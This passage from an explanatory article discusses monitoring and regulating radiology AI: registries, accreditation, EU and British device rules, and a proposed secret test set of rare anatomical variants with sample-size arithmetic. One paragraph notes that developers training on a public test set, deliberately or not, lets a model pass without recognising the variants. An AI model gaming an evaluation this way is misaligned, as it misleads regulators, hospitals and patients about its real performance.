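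A registry could also gather enough atypical cases to study, which no single hospital can do for the rarest variants. The college reports that 2,321 facilities use ACR Connect, the platform Assess-AI runs on, though not all of them take part in the registry. If a tenth of these facilities each contributed abdominal scans from 10,000 people a year, the total would include roughly 4,600 people with a horseshoe kidney. The standard breakdowns use characteristics such as age and type of scanner, so someone would have to search the reports to find these people.

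Like a local log, Assess-AI treats the final report as the correct answer, so it cannot detect errors that the AI and the report share. The college hopes to add clinical information from patients' records. It also acknowledges that radiologists often cannot verify measurements and risk scores by looking at the scan.

The college also runs ARCH-AI, a programme that recognises practices with good procedures for choosing, testing and monitoring AI. It drafted a professional standard, due to go to its council in spring 2026, as the basis for a future accreditation scheme like those for scanners.

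| Check | Errors it could catch | Errors it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past scans | Failures on local scanners and on any unusual cases the hospital includes | Failures on variants nobody thought to include |
| Limited trial | Missing or delayed results, frequent false alarms from clips or scars | Failures on rare variants |
| Log of disagreements | Errors that the radiologist corrects | Errors that the radiologist accepts or shares |
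| National registry | Problems with an update, and weak results on a variant if someone searches for it | Errors that the radiologist accepts or shares |
| Accreditation | Hospitals that do no testing or monitoring | Errors on individual scans |

Monitoring AI takes staff time that small practices may not have. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA would hold manufacturers responsible for monitoring generative products, although hospitals might also have a role. The American Hospital Association wants the agency to update adverse event reports to record problems specific to AI, including differences between a model's training data and a hospital's patients, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

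### European and British rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It places software that informs diagnosis in at least Class IIa, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before sale. Some older products can stay on the market under the previous rules until the end of 2028.

The EU's AI Act will add requirements for this kind of medical software. Test data must be sufficiently representative of the people the product will be used on, and the instructions must, where appropriate, give its performance for specific groups. Manufacturers must also design the product so that users can remain aware of automation bias. These requirements apply from 2 August 2027 under the Act's original text, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to August 2028.

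Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations of 2002 and also accepts products approved under EU rules. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers there have had stricter duties to collect information about their devices after sale, report serious incidents and look for trends in less serious ones. A trend report could in principle reveal repeated errors on scans of patients with implants, which individual reports might not.

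Neither system specifically requires tests on anatomical variants. The AI Act comes closest, but a test set can represent the population accurately and still contain almost nobody with a given variant.

### The case for compulsory rare-case tests

A regulator could solve that problem by requiring a separate test set of rare cases. RSNA and the American College of Radiology both want results for subgroups, but neither asked for such a test set in its comments on the petition.

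To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a manufacturer needs roughly 60 cases of each variant. A simpler test would require 29 correct answers in a row. A product with an error rate of 10% or more would have less than a 5% chance of passing. Finding 29 cases would take scans from about 14,500 people for horseshoe kidney and 290,000 for situs inversus. Testing 100 variants this way would require 2,900 images, each with a reliable diagnosis.

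If every manufacturer had to collect these images, small companies might give up, and others might remove findings from their products to avoid the tests. A shared collection would cost far less. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is already considering whether independent organisations could maintain test sets for generative products. The Assess-AI registry could help locate cases, since participating hospitals can trace an entry back to the original scan. The registry does not collect the images, so the hospitals would have to supply them and protect patients' privacy.

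The organisation would also have to keep the images secret and replace some of them regularly. Once a test set is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident, and a model may then pass without having learned to recognise the variants. Secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to check the test for mistakes, so the organisation would need independent experts to review it.

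A smaller mixed set would be a practical start. Mayer and colleagues used 200 images, which were enough to show a large average gap but not to measure performance on each variant. Half of the images should show typical anatomy, as in their set, so that a model cannot pass by reporting something unusual in every image.

The testing requirement should also depend on the product. A lung nodule detector needs to be tested on nipple shadows, surgical clips and large masses, but not on kidneys. Software that drafts reports covers every organ, so it needs the broadest test. Until the test collections are large enough to support a fair pass mark, regulators could only require manufacturers to publish their results. Hospitals could then compare products before buying, and radiologists would know which patients' scans to read without relying on the software.
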